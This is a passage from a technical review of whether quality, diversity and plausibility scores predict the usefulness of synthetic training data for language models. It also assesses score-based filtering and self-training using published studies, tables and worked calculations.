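This can't be the whole explanation, because mean distance to medoid doesn't use the real data and still had the highest correlation on tweets. How much the training sets differed from each other probably matters too. Chen and Zhong varied the prompts as well as the generators, and some prompts included no examples or background information. Cegin and colleagues gave every generator the same kind of prompt with human examples, then had it revise its output. Their sets were probably more alike, which would weaken the correlations.

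The number of real texts also affects the scores that use them. In the SQL experiments, raising it from 25 to 50 increased Mauve's average Spearman correlation from 0.23 to 0.67 and that of proxy-A-distance from 0.16 to 0.59. Mean distance to medoid hardly changed, as expected. Cegin and colleagues found Mauve no better than chance with ten human examples per label. But their samples totaled 70 examples for topics and 100 for the assistant task, more than the 50 in the SQL experiments, so a small sample may not fully explain the failure.

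The studies also measured success differently. Finding the single best of six generators is harder than finding three sets that beat the average.

### When diversity predicts accuracy

The strongest evidence for diversity comes from an experiment that varied it on purpose. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite school maths problems from GSM8K. They made seven training sets, each starting from between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems. Sets that started from fewer problems had more rewrites of each problem.

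They then compared each set with a reference set that contained one rewrite of every original problem. Their fidelity score measures how close each synthetic text is to its nearest reference text. Their diversity score measures how much farther apart the texts are when the matching must cover the whole reference set. Let N be the average distance to the nearest reference text, W the average distance under the best complete matching, and κ the average distance between two randomly drawn reference texts. Then

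fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

Suppose two reference texts lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and two synthetic texts both lie at 1. Each synthetic text is 1 away from the nearest reference text, so N is 1. A complete matching must pair one of them with the reference text at 10, so W is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Since κ is also 5, fidelity is 0.82 and diversity is 0.45. The synthetic texts are realistic but cover only half of the reference set.

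Across the seven sets, diversity correlated at 0.97 with the accuracy of a small Llama model trained on each. Fidelity correlated at −0.67, which was not statistically significant. Even with only seven points, the 95% interval for diversity runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1. The result is convincing for sets that differ in little else, but measuring diversity requires a broad reference set. Anyone with one could train on it directly, which in this experiment gave better results than training on the original problems.

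Diversity scores are less informative when data quality also varies. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) measured diversity from how each example would change a model's weights. This score correlated strongly with performance on varied benchmarks, but only when data quality was carefully controlled, and the paper warns against using it alone to compare sets from different sources. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that its own diversity score, NovelSum, predicted performance better than earlier diversity measures across 53 training sets. Those sets came from different data selection methods, so the result may not extend to sets from different generators.

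Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, provide a counterexample. They used GPT-3.5 to write training data for eight datasets on checking facts or answering questions about a passage. For all eight, models trained only on this data did worse than models trained on the same amount of human data, even though the synthetic data had fewer duplicates for five of them. In the fact-checking dataset SciFact, 9.9% of the human claims were duplicates, while none of the synthetic claims were.

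Duplicate rates are a crude measure of diversity because two questions can differ in wording but test the same thing. In this study, though, the synthetic questions also drew on more varied parts of the passages, while people mostly asked about the beginning. The synthetic text shared more wording with the passages, so a score based on word overlap with the source would also have favoured it over the human data.

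A few human examples made a large difference. Replacing up to 90% of the human data usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% lowered performance sharply. In sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones reliably improved the results. This effect can easily be hidden in averages over a whole set, because 125 examples are only 2.5% of the total.

### Scores that rise as the data gets worse

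In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) show how a single score can mislead. They studied synthetic conversations for testing AI agents that use tools, not for training models, but many of the same scores are used for training sets. In one experiment, they hid words in real conversations about tourist attractions and had a model fill the gaps. Hiding 90% of the words instead of 10% raised a standard diversity score, which estimates the effective number of different texts, from 10.8 to 25.0. But the share of the agents' final answers that resembled real ones fell from 64% to 24%.

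In another experiment, the whole set consisted of copies of one conversation. By the same measure, 99% of the final answers still resembled real ones, so the set would have passed a filter for realistic text, but its answers covered only 0.4% of the real answers.

The researchers also varied how many real conversations they gave a generator as examples. Surface scores for vocabulary overlap with the real text and closeness to it in embedding space improved with each increase from no examples to five. But when they gave the generator the same three examples each time instead of a single one, diversity fell from 12.5 to 7.3 and the mix of cities and attraction types moved further from that of the real data.

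### Response quality, difficulty and perplexity

A combination of scores might do better than any single score. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* with AgoraBench, a benchmark that compares six generators in nine settings. Each setting pairs one of three subjects (mathematics, code or instruction following) with one of three ways of producing data: writing new problems with answers, answering existing problems, or improving existing examples. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from each generator in each setting.

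They measured the share of a performance gap that training closed:

gap recovered = 100 · (student − base model) / (reference model − base model)

The reference was Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. If the base model scores 40, the reference 60 and the student 45, the student has recovered 25% of the gap. The table shows the results for new coding problems. GPT-4o rated difficulty and response quality from 1 to 5. HumanEval is a coding test run on the generators themselves.

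| Generator | HumanEval (%) | Difficulty | Response quality | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 3.48 | 3.95 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.5 | 3.45 | 3.59 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 3.52 | 2.51 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.4 | 3.42 | 3.96 | 41.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 | 4.03 | 4.03 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 89.0 | 3.50 | 3.74 | 12.6 |

Claude wrote the hardest problems and the best-rated answers, but its data recovered less than half as much of the gap as data from Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers had by far the lowest rating. The correlation between response quality and the gap recovered is about −0.25 in this table. Six generators are too few for this to be evidence of a negative relation, but the rating clearly failed to identify the best data.

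Kim and colleagues then combined nine measures, including response quality, difficulty, diversity, the generator's ability, and the untrained student's perplexity on the answers. They used principal component analysis, which compresses overlapping measures into a few combined ones. Five of these components explained 32.5% of the variance in the students' gains, or about 25% after correcting for fitting five weights to 54 results. The paper states that the components explain 93.4% of the variance in the gains, but that figure describes how well they summarise the nine measures.

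That is still better than the generator's own ability, which explained less than 10% of the variation in the gains or had no significant relation with them. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and scores averaged over texts don't account for the size of the set. In mathematics and instruction following, 50,000 examples from GPT-4o-mini trained better student models than 10,000 from GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost.

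### Different students, different rankings

A training set can suit one student model better than another. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five student models on solutions to maths problems from each of 11 reasoning models. Solutions from DeepSeek R1 were the second best for Llama-3.1-8B but only the seventh best for Qwen-2.5-3B. A score that ignores the student ranks the training sets the same way for both, so its ranking must be wrong for at least one of them. It could still be useful, because the two students' full rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.77.

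The researchers' own score depends on the student. It uses each token's surprisal, which is high when the student gives the token a low probability, and its rank among all the tokens the student could have predicted. The score is a solution's average rank divided by its average surprisal, and lower is better. A token that ranks third with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 1.3, while one that ranks 500th with a probability of 0.0001 has a ratio of 54. Good solutions should therefore contain tokens that the student ranks near the top but gives a fairly low probability. The score's Spearman correlation with student performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Surprisal alone predicted performance poorly, since both very predictable and very surprising solutions gave worse results.

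In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in text that models wrote without a prompt. A small Qwen2.5 model improved most when trained on its own text. Text from a larger Qwen2.5 model was the next most useful, followed by text from the stronger Qwen3-8B and then from a Llama model. The small model's average surprisal was nearly the same on its own text (9.10) as on the Llama text (9.01), but only its own text improved its reasoning.

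Higher embedding similarity to the test questions didn't help either. The researchers split the small model's text by whether each sample's cosine similarity to the nearest GSM8K problem was above or below 0.35. Training on either part improved GSM8K performance by almost the same amount. Both parts were mostly unrelated to the test, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from much closer matches.

Scores that use the student also have weaknesses. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) scores training data by the size and direction of the changes it would make to the student's weights. The score correlated strongly with results on GSM8K and MATH, but according to the paper, highly repetitive text can get a good score even though the student learns almost nothing from it. The student soon predicts the repetitions correctly, so they barely change its weights.

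Another option is to extrapolate from a short trial run. *TuneAhead* (2026) combines measurements from such a run with features of the training set to predict the trained model's accuracy. It was fitted to some models from a collection of more than 1,300 fine-tuned models and tested on others. It predicted accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to within three percentage points for 74.8% of the test models. That is accurate enough to reject a poor training set, but not to choose between two sets that would produce models one point apart.

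## Filtering training data by score

Researchers can use a score for a whole training set to choose between existing sets. To filter a set, they instead score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones, hoping that a student model will learn more from the smaller set than from the original. This can fail even when the score is good, because filtering also changes how many examples the student trains on and which questions they cover.

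### Four premises and two controls

The case for filtering rests on four premises:

1. The score ranks correct or relevant examples above incorrect or irrelevant ones.
2. Correct or relevant examples teach the student more.
3. Selecting by score doesn't remove too much of the set's variety or difficulty.
4. The better quality of the remaining examples outweighs the loss of the others.

Labels on individual examples are enough to check the first premise, but the other three require training runs. The obvious comparison, between a student trained on the filtered set and one trained on everything, mixes several effects. A student trained on a random subset of the same size separates them. Let F, R and A be the accuracy after training on the filtered set, the random subset and all the data. Then

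F − A = (F − R) − (A − R)

The first bracket is the gain from selection, and the second is the loss from having fewer examples. Suppose A is 70, R is 66 and F is 68. The score was useful, because the examples it chose raised accuracy by two points compared with random ones. But the cut-off was so strict that losing data lowered accuracy by four points, so filtering lowered accuracy by two points overall.

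Researchers also need to compare the score with a filter on answer correctness alone, because the score is worth adding only if it improves on that filter. Training questions usually come with answers, so a researcher can easily drop every explanation that ends in a wrong one. A plausibility score may detect some of the same mistakes. If it raises the share of correct examples from 60% to 75%, that increase may account for its entire advantage over random selection, but filtering with the answer key would have raised the share to 100%.

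Testing the third premise requires another comparison. When each question has several explanations, a researcher can keep the best-scored one for each question or apply a single cut-off to the whole set. Only the single cut-off can remove a question, so if models trained on equal-sized sets from the two methods performed differently, that would suggest that lost variety matters.

### Plausibility as an extra filter

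*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest test of a commonsense rating as a training filter. The researchers trained T5-large (0.7 billion parameters) to write a rationale and then answer the question. For the first training data, GPT-3 wrote five rationales per question, and the researchers kept only those that led GPT-3 to the correct answer.

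In the filtering experiments, T5-large trained on rationales that it wrote itself, over repeated rounds. One version kept every rationale that ended in the correct answer. Another also required minimum scores for three properties:

- Plausibility is Vera's rating of the rationale.
- Diversity is the share of word sequences that are distinct, calculated for sequences of two, three and four words and multiplied together. Repetitive text scores low.
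- Consistency is the amount by which the rationale raises the probability of the correct answer.

Two helper models supply the probabilities for consistency, one trained to answer with rationales and the other without:

consistency = p(correct answer | question, rationale) − p(correct answer | question)

The table shows accuracy on test questions, in percent, and the average Vera rating of the rationales that the trained models wrote.

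| Dataset | GPT-3's rationales only | Filtered by correct answer | All filters | Change from the extra filters | Vera rating, correct-answer filter | Vera rating, all filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | 57.64 | 61.57 | 61.35 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| QuaRel (more or less of a physical quantity) | 76.99 | 79.53 | 76.45 | −3.08 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
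| OpenBookQA | 63.65 | 65.86 | 56.63 | −9.23 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| NumerSense | 46.23 | 51.76 | 46.73 | −5.03 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| QASC | 58.64 | 57.78 | 57.02 | −0.76 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The extra filters lowered accuracy on all five datasets, by 3.7 points on average. On three of them, the student did worse than one trained only on GPT-3's rationales.

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 199 to 926 questions, so the drop is just one question on StrategyQA and seven on QASC. Only the 46-question drop on OpenBookQA is clearly larger than chance would explain. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16. The results are good evidence that the extra filters didn't help, but weaker evidence that such filters generally lower accuracy.

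Filtering the training rationales for plausibility or consistency also didn't reliably make the students' output more plausible or consistent. The students' Vera ratings rose slightly on three datasets but fell on OpenBookQA and NumerSense. Consistency fell on three datasets and rose on none.

Filtering may have done part of its damage by removing questions from the training data. In their main method, Ramnath and colleagues sampled only one or two new rationales per question in each round. If they did the same in the filtering experiments, rejecting a rationale often removed its question for that round. Vera may also give lower ratings to text on unfamiliar subjects, so a single cut-off would remove those subjects along with the bad rationales. Neither the third nor the fourth premise would then hold. Ramnath and colleagues didn't compare the filtered sets with random sets of the same size,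 so the cause remains uncertain.

The extra filters should have been useful on StrategyQA, because a bad rationale can easily end in the right answer when there are only two options. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, an accuracy of 57.6% means that it knows about 15% of the answers and guesses another 42% correctly, so nearly three quarters of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The share is probably lower on training questions, where models tend to be more accurate, but the correctness filter must still have passed many poor rationales. Vera didn't help, probably because StrategyQA depends on historical and other factual knowledge, which Vera isn't meant to judge.

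### Scores as labels instead of cut-offs

The same scores worked better when Ramnath and colleagues used them to label rationales instead of discarding the poor ones. Their method, MaRio, sorts the rationales from each round into five groups for each property and two groups by whether the answer was correct, then attaches a marker, called a control token, for each group. The model trains on the marked rationales, including the poor ones, and learns what kind of text goes with each marker. At test time, the researchers supply the markers for the best groups.

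MaRio adds the markers either all at once or one property at a time. Accuracy averaged 64.3% and 64.7%, respectively, over the five datasets, compared with 63.3% for the correct-answer filter and 59.6% for all the filters. The small advantage over the correct-answer filter may not come entirely from the markers, because MaRio's training also penalized the model for moving away from the one trained on GPT-3's rationales.

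Training with markers for one property at a time compares Vera more directly with the answer key. Relative to training only on GPT-3's rationales, markers for plausibility, based on Vera's ratings, raised average accuracy by 1.8 points. Markers for a correct answer raised it by 2.9 points and markers for consistency by 3.2, but both of those scores require the correct answer. The plausibility markers did worse than the correct-answer markers on every dataset. Vera's ratings may account for some of the 1.8-point gain, but extra training on the model's own text could also have produced part of it.

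However, training for accuracy alone can produce rationales that people like less. On QuaRel, the correct-answer filter raised accuracy by 2.5 points without changing the average Vera rating. On OpenBookQA, the filtered model's rationales and MaRio's had nearly the same automatic scores, but most raters preferred MaRio's on 70% of the questions and the filtered model's on 23%. The raters also saw the correct answer, so their preferences may partly reflect which rationale supported it.

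### Estimating training value directly

Plausibility and similarity only indirectly measure what a student model will learn from an example. In *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering*, Yue, Yao and Sun (2022) instead trained a filter on the improvement in the student's accuracy. The student's task was reading comprehension, which means finding the answer to a question in a passage. They used a model to generate questions about a new kind of passage, such as news stories, for which only 1,000 human-written questions were available.

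The filter, called a question value estimator, is a BERT model that reads a question, its answer and the passage. It learns as follows:

1. The estimator gives a value to each of 80 generated questions.
2. The program keeps each question with a probability equal to its value.
3. The student trains briefly on the questions that remain.
4. The change in the student's accuracy on the 1,000 human questions becomes the reward.
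5. The program updates the estimator and returns the student to its original state.

If vᵢ is the value of question i, and sᵢ is 1 if the program keeps it and 0 if not, the probability of a particular selection is

π = Π vᵢ^sᵢ · (1 − vᵢ)^(1 − sᵢ)

The update changes the estimator in the direction that increases the reward times log π, which makes a selection more likely if it improved the student and less likely if it made the student worse. A single reward for up to 80 questions gives little information about any one of them, but questions that often appear in successful selections gradually gain value over 2,000 repetitions.

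Yue and colleagues then trained students on the 60% of questions with the highest values and compared them with students trained on other selections. One common filter keeps a question if an existing model gives the expected answer. Another keeps the questions that the generator assigned the highest probability. The table shows F1, which here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

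| Filter | Questions kept (%) | NewsQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Existing model gives the expected answer | 43–63 | 60.8 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| Generator's probability | 60 | 61.2 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 61.7 |
| Estimated value | 60 | 61.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |

Neither common filter improved the average. The value estimator raised it by 2.0 points, although more than half of that gain came from TriviaQA. The comparison doesn't include a random subset, but the filter based on the generator's probability kept the same number of questions and did worse on all four datasets, so the number of questions can't explain the difference between these two filters. Students trained on the value estimator's selection also did better than those trained on all the questions, which supports the fourth premise for this filter.

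To find out why, three people judged 200 generated questions. They marked whether each question matched its answer and, if so, whether it was at least as hard as one a person had written. All three filters were about equally good at excluding mismatched questions, which made up 12% to 14% of what they kept. They differed more in how many of the questions that met both criteria they kept. The filter that relied on an existing model kept 47.5% of these, the one based on the generator's probability kept 51.7%, and the value estimator kept 59.3%.

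A random 60% of the questions would also contain about 60% of the hard ones. The value estimator therefore kept hard questions at about the rate expected by chance, while the generator's probability favoured easy ones. Requiring an existing model to answer correctly removes questions that the model can't answer yet but could learn from.

The value estimator takes more work to set up than Vera or cosine similarity because it needs labelled questions and thousands of short training runs. Its values also reflect one student model and one kind of question. It is closer to a direct test than to the other scores, but once trained, it can rate new examples with little compute.

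### Hard examples and wrong ones

Correct examples can also be too easy to teach a student much. *QADYNAMICS* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied this with multiple-choice questions that a program had made from knowledge bases. The program turned part of each fact into a question, used the rest as the correct answer and took wrong options from other facts. As a result, some answers labelled correct were wrong, and some supposedly wrong options were true.

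Their method, QaDynamics, trains a model on the questions and saves copies of it along the way. For each copy, let Sᵢ be the average surprisal of the words when option i follows the question. The copy's confidence that a distractor, meaning a wrong option, is indeed wrong is

confidence = 1 − exp(−Sᵢ) / Σ exp(−Sₖ)

where the sum covers all the options. Suppose the frozen bottle question has the options "cracks", "stays as it was" and "turns soft", with surprisals of 1, 1.5 and 3. The confidence is 0.65 for "stays as it was" and 0.92 for "turns soft". QaDynamics averages these figures over the saved copies and removes the easiest distractor, in this case "turns soft".

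It also removes whole questions if the model has very low confidence in the labelled answer even after training, because the label may be wrong. It does the same if the model barely distinguishes the labelled answer from a distractor, because the distractor may also be true.

Shi and colleagues trained a larger model on different selections and tested it on five commonsense benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

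| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All questions | 73.0 |
| Random two thirds | 72.4 |
| Random half | 69.8 |
| Random third | 72.7 |
| Easiest third | 72.2 |
| Hardest third | 73.5 |
| Hardest third, suspect questions removed | 74.9 |
| Hardest half, suspect questions and easiest distractors removed | 76.0 |

Unlike the previous two studies, this one includes a random control. The best selection takes the hardest half of the questions and removes one of the three options from each, which leaves about a third of the original data, so it is comparable in size to a random third. It scored 3.3 points above the random third, which scored only 0.3 points below the full set. Filtering therefore gained 3.0 points over using all the questions. The best selection also scored 1.1 points above the hardest third without suspect questions, but it both used more questions and dropped the easy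 distractors, so the difference can't be attributed to either change alone.

The random subsets also show how noisy these results are. A random half did 2.9 points worse than a random third, mostly because of an 11-point drop on WinoGrande. More data should not have that effect, so the 3.3-point gain from selection, based on what appear to be single runs, deserves some caution. The benefit of removing suspect questions is more convincing because it appeared twice, as a gain of 1.4 points in the hardest third and 1.5 points in the hardest half without the easy distractors.

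Five graduate students who specialise in commonsense research judged samples of 100 questions from several of these sets. They marked whether the question and its labelled answer formed a plausible piece of knowledge, and whether any distractor was also correct.

| Training data | Plausible (%) | Wrong label (%) | True distractor (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80 | 18 | 30 | 73.0 |
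| Hardest third | 67 | 26 | 32 | 73.5 |
| Hardest third, suspect labels removed | 81 | 15 | 35 | 73.8 |
| Hardest third, suspect distractors removed | 68 | 25 | 22 | 74.7 |
| Hardest third, both removed | 76 | 17 | 25 | 74.9 |

The hardest third was less plausible than the whole set but produced a slightly better student model. Removing suspect distractors raised accuracy by 1.2 points with almost no change in plausibility, while removing suspect labels raised plausibility by 14 points but accuracy by only 0.3. Ranking these sets by plausibility would have put the second-best training set near the bottom.

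Among the hard questions, removing errors of both kinds gave the best result. But hard questions and wrong ones overlap, so a plausibility filter with a strict cut-off on the whole set removes both.

### Similarity filtering on flight requests

Filtering by similarity has had one fairly clear success, in a different task. *Task-driven augmented data evaluation* (Golovneva, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a separate study from ROSCOE, used ATIS, a collection of spoken requests about air travel. A model has to identify what the speaker wants (the intent) and label details such as cities and dates. Over 70% of the requests concern flights, while some intents have only a few examples. The researchers generated 7,519 more requests for the rarer intents.

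Their best filter uses the word-overlap metric BLEU. For a generated request u with intent j, the score is

maxBLEU = BLEU(u, real requests with intent j) − max over i ≠ j of BLEU(u, real requests with intent i)

Suppose one generated request has an overlap of 0.7 with its own intent and 0.6 with another, while a second request has overlaps of 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting the overlap with the other intent gives scores of 0.1 and 0.4, so the second request ranks higher, and it is less likely to have the wrong label. Comparing each request only with its own intent would rank the first higher.

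The table shows sentence accuracy, the share of requests for which the trained model got the intent and every detail right.

| Generated requests added to the 4,978 real ones | Number added | Sentence accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.2 |
| All | 7,519 | 85.3 |
| High maxBLEU | 2,637 | 90.0 |
| Approved by a classifier that gives rare intents more weight | 2,503 | 89.6 |
| Enough words in common with the same intent | 3,317 | 89.4 |
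| High embedding similarity to the same intent | under 2,000 | 88.6 |
| Approved by a classifier without the weighting | 4,739 | 83.8 |

Adding all the generated requests lowered accuracy by almost four points, so the filters had many bad examples to remove. Adding only the requests that the maxBLEU filter selected raised accuracy above its original level. Golovneva and colleagues also found that these requests gave higher accuracy than the same number chosen at random, at a lenient significance level of p < 0.1. This supports the second premise, that models learn more from better-scored examples.

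The benefit over using no generated data was only 0.7 points, or about seven of the 893 test requests. The paper reports an improvement of up to 33% for rare intents, but that figure comes from an intent with a single test request, averaged over several training runs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 61% on requests about cities, but the test set had only six of these.

Filtering by embedding similarity gave worse results than using no generated data. The word-overlap filter followed the same procedure, so the choice of measure probably explains the difference between the two. The embeddings were averages of word vectors, an older method, and a modern sentence encoder might do better. But the filter would still compare each request only with its own intent, which doesn't directly show whether the request fits another intent better.

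### Model ratings against random selection

More recently, *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings from a strong model, DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and DeepSeek-V3 rated each solution from 1 to 5 on consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict whether these ratings would be high or low from the internal states of Qwen3-1.7B, a model that takes much less compute to run.

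They ranked the solutions by each method and trained an older Llama model on the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on. Both rankings generally led to higher accuracy than random subsets of the same size, with some fluctuations at middle sizes. The classifiers, which need little compute, did about as well as DeepSeek-V3. As the selected sets grew, accuracy rose, then fell as worse solutions entered, then rose again with the larger quantity of data. Whether the third and fourth premises hold can therefore depend on the cut-off.

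The experiment compares filtering by rating with random filtering, but not with filtering by whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek-V3 gave a factual accuracy rating of 3 or less to about 15% of the GSM8K solutions, 45% of the MATH solutions and 91% of the GPQA solutions. Many of these solutions probably had wrong answers, which the answer keys could have identified without any ratings. The experiment therefore shows that filtering by rating is better than random filtering, but not that the ratings improve on a check of the final answer.

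The ratings also couldn't order the best solutions. On each of the five aspects, between 83% and 97% of GSM8K solutions received a 5. Even if no solution fell short on more than one aspect, at least 47% must have received a 5 on all of them. The top 40% are therefore all tied when ranked by these ratings, and the choice among them has nothing to do with their quality. In that range, the filter's advantage over random selection comes entirely from excluding lower-rated solutions.

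### Removing bad data without finding the best

Most successful filters may work by excluding bad examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, using the web text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. A common method trains a classifier to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, then keeps the pages that the classifier scores as most like the collection. Researchers often assume that these pages resemble the collection.

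Write p_T(x) for the probability of a text in the trusted collection and p_W(x) for its probability in the web text. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

s(x) = p_T(x) / ( p_T(x) + p_W(x) )

The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose text A has a probability of 0.02 in the trusted collection and 0.04 in the web text, while text B has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Text A is twice as probable in the trusted collection, but B scores 0.91 and A only 0.33, because B is much rarer in the web text. A text can score well because it is unlike ordinary web pages, many of which are bad.

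The experiments fit this explanation. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on the easy part of ARC. But with most of the trusted collections, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the text of the collection itself. The researchers divided one collection into tenths by classifier score and found that stricter filtering improved predictions for the highest-scored tenth but made them much worse for the lowest. In effect, the classifier had filtered the trusted collection too, giving higher scores to the texts least like web text and closest to the test questions.

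In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues kept the top 20% of web pages as a new trusted collection, large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained on this collection scored 50.1%. They then trained a classifier to recognise the collection and used it to select the top 1% of web pages. A model trained on those pages scored 53.8%. Filtered text can therefore be better training data than the text the filter was trained to recognise. But the second selection was also much stricter, which may explain some of the difference.

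The researchers also tested the classifier's score against a stricter definition of quality, under which a model trained on cleaner text should predict dirtier text at least as well as a model trained on the dirtier text. This mostly held when they scrambled words to make text dirtier, but not when they ranked text by the classifier's score. The score seems to reflect style and subject more than general quality, and it helps because the selected subjects suit the tests.

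A strict cut-off wastes data if the filter works mainly by removing bad examples. When a score separates only the worst tenth of the examples from the rest, keeping the top-scored tenth raises average usefulness no more than dropping the worst tenth does, but it discards 90% of the data instead of 10%.

Such waste matters less in web filtering than in most other uses. Nait Saada and colleagues chose cut-offs to leave enough text to train on without repetition, so their comparisons don't include the harm from having less data. A set of a few thousand generated explanations has no such surplus. A sensible starting point there is to drop wrong answers and the lowest-scored examples, then make the cut-off stricter only while the filtered set keeps outperforming both a random subset of the same size and the full set of correct answers.

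## Repeated selection on the same score

Filtering once only selects among existing texts. In self-training, a model trains on the selected texts and writes new ones, which researchers filter with the same score, often for several rounds. The score then affects what the model writes as well as which texts remain. Each round can start from better material than the last, but the new texts may also differ more and more from those researchers used to check the score, and any fault the score doesn't detect can pass into the next round's training data.

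### Three rounds of Vicuna's stories

Bian and colleagues ran three rounds of self-training with Vicuna. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes five stories for each training question.
2. The researchers keep the stories that turn a wrong answer into a right one.
3. They add each story's Vera rating to its BERT similarity to the question, and keep the half with the highest totals.
4. They fine-tune the model on these stories and use it to write the next round's.

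The training questions came from eight of the 28 datasets, 200 from each. Vicuna had answered all of them wrongly, and at least one story had corrected each answer. This left between 2,269 and 2,447 stories per round. The table shows average accuracy on separate test questions, in percent.

| Datasets | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 used for training | 51.96 | 52.32 | 53.26 | 52.12 |
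| The 20 others | 55.30 | 55.57 | 55.16 | 55.08 |

The total score rose in every round for stories about both training and test questions. Accuracy peaked in round 2 on the training datasets and in round 1 on the others.

All of these changes are small. About two thirds of the gain in round 2 comes from about eight more correct answers on two school science datasets, which have 123 and 125 questions. Counting every question equally reduces the gain from 1.3 points to 0.8. If a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the 0.8-point gain would be about 0.55 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

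The method worked well on the glue stick question. Before training, Vicuna wrote a story about decorating a cake and answered "kitchen drawer". By round 3, its story was set in an office and its answer was correct. Vera's rating had risen from 0.66 to 0.81, and similarity from 0.83 to 0.87. But overall accuracy on CommonsenseQA, the source of the question, fell from 47.1% to 43.7%, or about 40 fewer correct answers.

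The new story also states that adults use glue sticks in an office, although the prompt tells the model not to mention the options. The wrong-to-right step can reward stories that give away the answer. That check isn't available for a new question, so a model that has learned to do this may state a wrong answer.

### What the scores added

In an ablation that removed the scoring step, Bian and colleagues trained Vicuna once on stories that had corrected an answer. Comparing the result with round 1 gives an estimate of the effect of scoring.

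| Datasets | No training | Correct-answer step only | Correct-answer step and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 used for training | 51.96 | 51.36 | 52.32 |
| The 20 others | 55.30 | 54.33 | 55.57 |

The correct-answer step alone lowered accuracy on 22 of the 28 datasets. Adding the scores raised accuracy by 1.0 points on the training datasets and 1.2 points on the others, to slightly above that of the untrained model.

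The ablated method did worse than round 1 on 23 of the 28 datasets. Bian and colleagues report that it did worse on all of them, but that is true only if it is compared with the best of the three rounds on each dataset. If each dataset were a coin flip, a result as lopsided as 23 of 28 would occur about once in 1,000 times. But the datasets all depend on the same two training runs, and one unlucky run could lower accuracy on most of them.

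This is the study's best evidence for filtering by the two scores, whereas the filters in the work on MaRio lowered accuracy. However, the study didn't compare the filtered stories with a random half. Bian and colleagues varied the share they kept from 10% to 100%, with the same number of training steps each time, and 50% gave the highest accuracy. But that test also lacked random subsets, and it used only 2,800 questions, so differences of about a point could be noise.

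### Why the wider score dominates a sum

In a sum of two scores, the one that varies more has more influence on the ranking. Let σ_V and σ_B be the standard deviations of Vera's rating V and BERT similarity B, and ρ the correlation between them. The correlation of the total T with Vera's rating is

r(T, V) = (σ_V + ρσ_B) / √(σ_V² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Vσ_B)

Suppose Vera's rating and embedding similarity are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.03. Their sum then correlates at 0.98 with Vera's rating and at only 0.20 with similarity. By the selection-gain formula, keeping the half with the highest sums raises the average rating by 0.78 standard deviations and the average similarity by 0.16.

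Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them would make both correlations 0.71. Equal influence isn't necessarily best, because the weights should depend on how well each score predicts usefulness, which a plain sum doesn't account for. BERT similarities usually fall in a narrow range, so Vera's rating probably dominated the filter. That may have been lucky, because Vera's rating had the higher correlation with accuracy across datasets (0.612 against 0.226). If the encoder had given widely spread similarities, the same formula would have favoured similarity, the weaker predictor.

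The influence of each score can also shift during training. Vera's rating can't exceed 1, so if training pushes most stories towards that limit, the ratings bunch together and similarity starts to determine the ranking. In the glue stick example, Vera's rating rose by 0.001 between rounds 2 and 3, while similarity rose by 0.026.

When Ramnath and colleagues trained a model on the product of their scores, its average accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 64.3% when the model received a separate marker for each score. The product can also rank rationales wrongly, because the consistency score can be negative. If two rationales have the same negative consistency and differ only in plausibility, the more plausible one gets the lower product unless consistency is rescaled first.

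### Goodhart's law

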